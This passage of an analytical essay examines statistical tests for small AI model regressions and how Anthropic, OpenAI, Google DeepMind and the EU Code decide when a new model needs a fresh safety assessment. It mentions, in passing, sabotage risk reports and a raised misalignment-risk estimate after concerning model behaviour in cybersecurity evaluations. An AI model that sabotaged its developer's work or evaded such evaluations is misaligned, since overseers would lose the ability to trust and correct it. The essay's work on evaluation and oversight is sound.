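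InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic was relying even more on evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary software tests. This is a good objection for the third fault, because code that picks the most probable tokens has a correct output, which engineers can check directly instead of inferring a bug from a benchmark score. But such a test wouldn't have caught the routing fault.

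### Counting only the disagreements

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed a more sensitive benchmark test for small losses of this kind. It adapts a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947, which uses only the questions on which two versions disagree. Let b be the number that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, and c the number the other way round. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so b should be about half of b + c. The P value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses. For large counts, this is close to using

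z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The Amazon team tested it on openly available models with 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Most of the altered versions used quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. One altered version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, used less precise numbers for its working memory of the text, and its score fell by 0.79 points. The two versions disagreed on 9% of the questions, which works out to about 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. That gives a z of 4.2, whereas treating the two scores as independent would have given only 1.8.

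The method also has to avoid false alarms. Kübler and colleagues ran the unaltered model again in four ways that in theory should make no difference, such as on an older chip or just a second time. Rounding errors still changed the marks on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, but the test didn't flag any of the four. On one benchmark the score changed by more than half a point, so a rule that treated every change of that size as real would have raised a false alarm.

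Their results also show that statistical significance does not always settle whether two versions are equivalent. The intervals below come from the published differences and standard errors. The last row uses Miller's fictional models, with Dreadnought as the old version.

| Comparison | Measured loss (points) | 90% interval | Significantly worse? | Shown to be within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
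| Llama 8B, same model run again | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B, less precise working memory | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 8B, less precise working memory | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes | No |
| Galleon against Dreadnought on HumanEval | 3.1 | −0.4 to 6.6 | No | No |

According to the paper, the test can confidently attribute even a 0.3-point drop to real degradation, but the evidence for that is thinner than for the larger drops. It comes from the 70B model in the table, which had a P value of 0.025 when all the questions were pooled. The researchers made 17 comparisons, and if there had been no real differences, the chance of at least one P value that low would have been about 35%. They also calculated two other P values for each comparison, one for a large drop on a single benchmark and one combining the P values from all the benchmarks, and flagged a version if any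 of the three was below 0.05. That can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations. The 0.79-point drop, with a P value of 0.00002, would still be significant after any reasonable correction.

The test also found a serious fault. One compressed version of the 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. When the researchers spot-checked it in different software, the loss was much smaller, which points to a bug in the program that ran the model.

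Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions whose marks are unlikely to change, because questions on which the versions agree add nothing to the test. They ran the small Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness, and 5,604 of the 12,032 questions got the same mark every time. Removing these questions cut the test nearly in half and kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements in two later comparisons. This saves money when the changes resemble random noise, as quantization errors seem to, but it is riskier for unknown faults. For example, a bug that inserts Thai characters could spoil answers to questions the model had always got right, and the shorter test would omit those questions.

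### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar problem returned within a year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the coding agent worse in March and April 2026, although the underlying models hadn't changed.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits were making the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower performance and much shorter delays. Users gave the loss in performance more weight than Anthropic had, and the company reversed the decision on April 7. The tests had detected the loss, but users and Anthropic disagreed about what margin was acceptable.

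The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or its own use of the product. The bug arose only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions when the company tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

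On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss in performance. During the later investigation, the company removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. It gave no error bar, and the largest drop among many evaluations is likely somewhat exaggerated. But the earlier finding of no loss applied only to the tasks Anthropic had chosen to test.

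Users had found signs of the change in their own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 actions, and found that the agent had become more likely to edit files before researching the problem. With that many actions, even a small shift would be easy to detect, but a change in the work people gave the agent could also have caused it. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match the ones she found.

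Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, have more employees use the public version, and introduce risky changes gradually. If the company chooses at random who gets a change first, a gradual release also allows it to compare users with and without the new version over the same days, so a general rise in complaints would affect both groups.

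## Rules that compare a new model with an earlier one

A full safety assessment tests, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could sabotage its own developer's work. It can take a month. Companies and the EU have therefore written rules that let a developer do less when a new model is close enough to one it has already assessed. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide which earlier model is the reference, what to measure, how large a difference matters, how to allow for error and when to change the reference.

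The ten-version series can illustrate these rules. Suppose the versions come out two months apart, so version 10 arrives 18 months after version 1, and only version 1 has had a full assessment. As before, each version is 1 point better than the last, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. Some rules also use effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, each version has 1.44 times the effective compute of the one before it, and version 10 has 27 times that of version 1.

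### Four times the compute, or six months

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it had at least four times the effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant areas, or six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and similar improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

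A new model has K times the effective compute of an old one if it performs as well as the old one would have with K times the training compute. For example, if a company uses twice as much computing power and a training method that is 1.5 times as efficient, the new model has three times the effective compute, which is below the threshold. Using three times as much computing power with that method would give 4.5 times the effective compute, which is above the threshold.

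Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the main training run. It had no metric for later improvements, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolds, so it measured them in calendar months. Two versions built from the same pretrained model could have identical effective compute even if the second was much better, and then only elapsed time would trigger a full assessment.

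In the invented series, version 4 triggers the rule six months after version 1, with three times the effective compute. Version 4 then becomes the reference, and versions 7 and 10 trigger the rule in turn. Without the calendar condition, version 5 would be the first to trigger the rule, at 4.3 times version 1's effective compute.

Small gains add up under this rule because the reference changes only when a model gets a full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each version with its immediate predecessor, the ratio would have been 1.44 every time, and the compute condition would never have triggered.

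The two conditions also make up for each other's weaknesses. If progress sped up to 81-fold a year, the example of a doubled pace in Anthropic's current policy, six months would bring a ninefold increase, but the compute condition would trigger an assessment in less than four months. If a company stopped scaling up and only fine-tuned, the calendar condition would still trigger an assessment.

The rule made no allowance for measurement error. If measurements were unbiased but noisy, a model at exactly four times the effective compute would measure below the threshold about half the time, and by default would get no more testing. In the full assessment, by contrast, Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed a dangerous threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

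The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective compute below each dangerous threshold. Anthropic removed the requirement in 2024, saying its techniques couldn't give confident predictions about such buffers.

### When a system card counts

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current on December 2. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of any model it releases that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't define "significantly", specify a test or mention measurement error.

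An analysis counts if it appears in a Risk Report, a system card or any other public document. Anthropic publishes system cards with new models, so the model used as the reference can be replaced by a newer one at every release.

If each version in the series comes with a system card that analyses its risks, and "significantly" means a statistically significant gain, each new version has about a 7% chance of triggering the comparison rule. This is lower than the 8% power calculated earlier because that figure includes results in the wrong direction. On average, the nine later versions would trigger the rule less than once in total. If "significantly" instead means a true gain of 5 points, none of them should trigger it.

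The reference seems to have changed less often at first. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, version 3.0 required Anthropic to discuss how a significantly more capable model affected the previous Risk Report. If only Risk Reports served as references, model version 3 in the series would be compared with version 1 and would have a 16% chance of triggering the rule.

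A moving reference matters less when every release already has a published analysis, as in this example, because the rule exists to make Anthropic publish one. But if Anthropic concludes in each system card only that the new version adds little to its predecessor's risk, all nine conclusions could be right while the total risk rose a lot, as with the chain of drugs. Assessing the risk in absolute terms avoids this, because the conclusion then doesn't depend on a reference model.

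Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to assess absolute risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. It would therefore not have to detect a change before reviewing the series. With a report every six months, the reviews would come at about versions 4, 7 and 10, much as under the 2025 rule.

Some models could go more than six months before a report covers them. A report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not be covered for nearly seven months. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows 3.6-fold in seven months, close to the fourfold increase that used to require a full assessment.

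The August 2026 report covered models as of July 15, and Claude Opus 5 came out later that month. Zvi Mowshowitz commented in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic allowed the lag to avoid last-minute changes and so make the reports more thorough. The lag matters little compared with the interval between reports, since a month adds only about 20% to effective compute at that growth rate.

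The consequences of a trigger have also changed. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to restrict a model if a full assessment showed that it needed stronger safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy included a similar promise to pause development and deployment. The 2026 comparison rule requires only a published analysis. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

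### A stronger model that Anthropic didn't release

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff made heavy use of an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described it as a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

Whether Model 2 was significantly more capable depends on the measure. Lü (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that it scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with an error range too wide to tell the two apart. But on the 449 problems in CoBench, Anthropic's internal test, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. That difference is significant in an unpaired test if the problems are independent (z = 3.8).

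Comparing a new model with all earlier ones, as Anthropic does for public releases, makes the test harder to pass. Mythos Preview scored higher on CoBench (54.8%) than its successor did, and against that score Model 2's z falls to 2.4. The best of many earlier scores is also likely to have been raised by chance, as with the 100 skills written for coding agents.

The rule for internal models is based on risk instead of capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed in public. Anthropic covered Model 2 in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so the comparison on the index didn't decide whether that model got a review.

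The internal rule has become more important since November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. A model that stays inside the company can't trigger the rule for public releases, and the internal rule doesn't cover chemical and biological weapons. That gap probably matters little while outsiders can't use the model, but someone could steal it.

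### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a voluntary way to meet them. Under the Code, a provider must complete a full risk assessment before putting a new model on the market, however similar it is to an earlier one, but can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

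If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, its provider doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access after release, publish a summary of its report or update the report every six months. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the provider can also skip independent evaluation, and the information needed for the comparison is usually available only for a provider's own models. Companies will therefore mostly compare their new models with their old ones.

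To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider can disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also expect no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that would increase the risk. The Code gives no figures for "negligible", "minor" or "material".

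The choice of interpretation makes a large difference. This is the chance that version 2 would meet the benchmark condition when compared with version 1, if it is 1 point better on every benchmark and the benchmarks have independent errors:

| Interpretation | One benchmark | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The measured score is no higher | 32% | 0.3% |
| The score has not risen significantly | 93% | 70% |
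| The test shows that any rise is below 3 points | 24% | 0.1% |

The second interpretation is the most lenient, and under it providers benefit from using small, noisy tests. It is also hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement of a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison. Under the first interpretation, adding benchmarks would exclude almost every model. Even a model exactly as capable as the reference model would have only a 3% chance of scoring no higher on all five benchmarks.

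A model excused in this way can apparently become a reference itself. A model usually qualifies as a reference when its provider completes the full assessment, finds the risks acceptable and gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model. Providers of excused models also take all of these steps, and they have to justify the excuse in the report. The conditions don't seem to require that outsiders have evaluated the reference.

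So each version could qualify against the one before it. With one benchmark and the lenient interpretation, there is about an even chance that versions 2 through 10 would all qualify this way, in which case no independent evaluator would have to test any of them. Version 10 would have only a 1% chance of qualifying against version 1.

Two other provisions limit this kind of drift. Before each release, the provider must still judge the model's risks against the provider's own acceptance criteria, which include measurable levels of capability. Those criteria don't automatically rise when the reference does, although the provider can revise them. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or apply the full rules.

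The six-month update, however, provides less protection than Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are due on schedule even when a comparison finds nothing. Under the Code, a provider can skip the update if it finds the model "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk, if the model hasn't changed, or if a more capable one is due within a month.

The Code has a different rule for changes to a model already on the market. The provider must update its report if there are reasonable grounds to think that a change has materially undermined the case for the model's safety. If the change is deliberate, the provider must finish the update before the changed model goes on sale. Serious incidents can also require an update, whatever the model's scores. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, which it attributed to reports of how models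 had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Another clause compares a model with other developers' models. It exempts a model from the Code's security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. An improvement in the best downloadable model can therefore exempt more models that haven't changed.

### New models and updates at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

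OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

Both companies later dropped these numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 revision covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but incremental updates only if their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version requires a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released outside the company. Later versions of the same model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

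Under these newer rules, whether a release must be assessed can depend more on its label than on any measurement. If a company calls all ten versions new frontier models, it has to assess all ten. If it calls versions 2 to 10 updates, gains of 1 point might never trigger another assessment. Neither company says clearly whether small updates should be compared with the previous version or with the last one assessed.

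The table shows how each rule applies to the versions after version 1. For the two oldest rules, we assume that the reference is the last model tested.

| Rule | Reference | Trigger | When the reference changes | Versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Last model tested (assumed) | More than twice the effective compute | At each test | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Last model tested (assumed) | Six times the effective compute, or three months | At each test | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
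| Anthropic, 2025 | Last model fully assessed | Four times the effective compute, or six months | At each full assessment | 4, 7, 10 |
| Anthropic, 2026: comparison | All models analysed in public | "Significantly more capable" | At each public analysis | Probably none or one |
| Anthropic, 2026: Risk Report | None | Three to six months | Never | About 4, 7 and 10, or more often |
| EU Code: full assessment | None | A new model | Never | All, if they are new models |
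| EU Code: outside evaluation | A safe reference model | More than a negligible or minor gain | When the provider chooses another | Depends on the interpretation |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Unclear for updates | A new frontier model, or a large enough gain in an update | Unclear | All if new models, perhaps none if updates |

None of the company rules specifies how to treat error in the comparison. The EU Code does mention it, but without a number.

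### Frequent tests or thorough ones

If every release were tested in full, it wouldn't matter which earlier model a developer compared it with, but full testing takes staff and time. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In the first year, Anthropic finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

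Poor elicitation does more harm than ordinary noise. Random error can push a score up or down, but leaving out a useful technique nearly always makes the model look weaker. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. If testers examine the old model thoroughly and the new one in a hurry, they can miss a real gain, and adding more questions to the test won't fix that.

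In the invented series, the longer interval would raise the largest gain between full tests only from 2 points to 3. Better tests are probably worth that increase, as long as the company uses the extra time to improve them. But if progress is twice as fast, the gain over the same six months could be twice as large. A calendar rule doesn't depend on statistical power, but it can't limit how much a model changes before the next review.

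Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, and argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on. Flexibility does have some advantages in deciding when to test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were indistinguishable on Anthropic's general index, yet one was probably much better at writing exploits, a difference that a person can consider but that a rule based on one score would leave out. But outsiders can't easily check a company's judgment that its new model isn't significantly more capable, the way they can check whether six months have passed, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

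### When the reference gets old

Anthropic has also used a fixed reference. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. It made the promise because ruling out a dangerous level of research ability was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. The first such report, on Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026.

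If version 1 of the invented series is the reference and "clearly" means "by a statistically significant amount", this rule works like the fixed baseline described earlier. It would usually flag version 7 and nearly every later release, so it eventually stops separating the models that need more attention from those that don't.

The AI Act's compute threshold has the same problem. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs wrote that they had drafted the safety rules for about 5 to 15 providers, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the European Commission to update the threshold and to review the safety chapter regularly, perhaps every two years.

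Tests can also saturate, meaning they can no longer detect improvement. According to Lü, Anthropic's August report acknowledged that this had happened to its most concrete task-based evaluations.

A harder test solves this only if evaluators can also run the old model on it. The EU Code requires providers to keep descriptions of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Those records preserve the old scores but can't show how the old model would do on a new test. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. It should therefore be able to run new tests on its retired models, although outside evaluators would need its help.

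When a developer has to replace a reference, it can link the old and new ones by testing them together. Suppose that halfway through the series, version 5 replaces version 1 as the reference and a new test replaces the old one. The total gain is the gain from version 1 to version 5 on the old test plus the gain from version 5 to version 10 on the new one. Each part has a standard error of 2.12 points, so the total has a standard error of 3.0, and the z for the 9-point gain falls from 4.2 to 3.0. Power is still about 85%, far higher than if the developer changed the reference and the test at every release. The developer can also reduce the error by running the outgoing reference many more times on both tests before retiring it.
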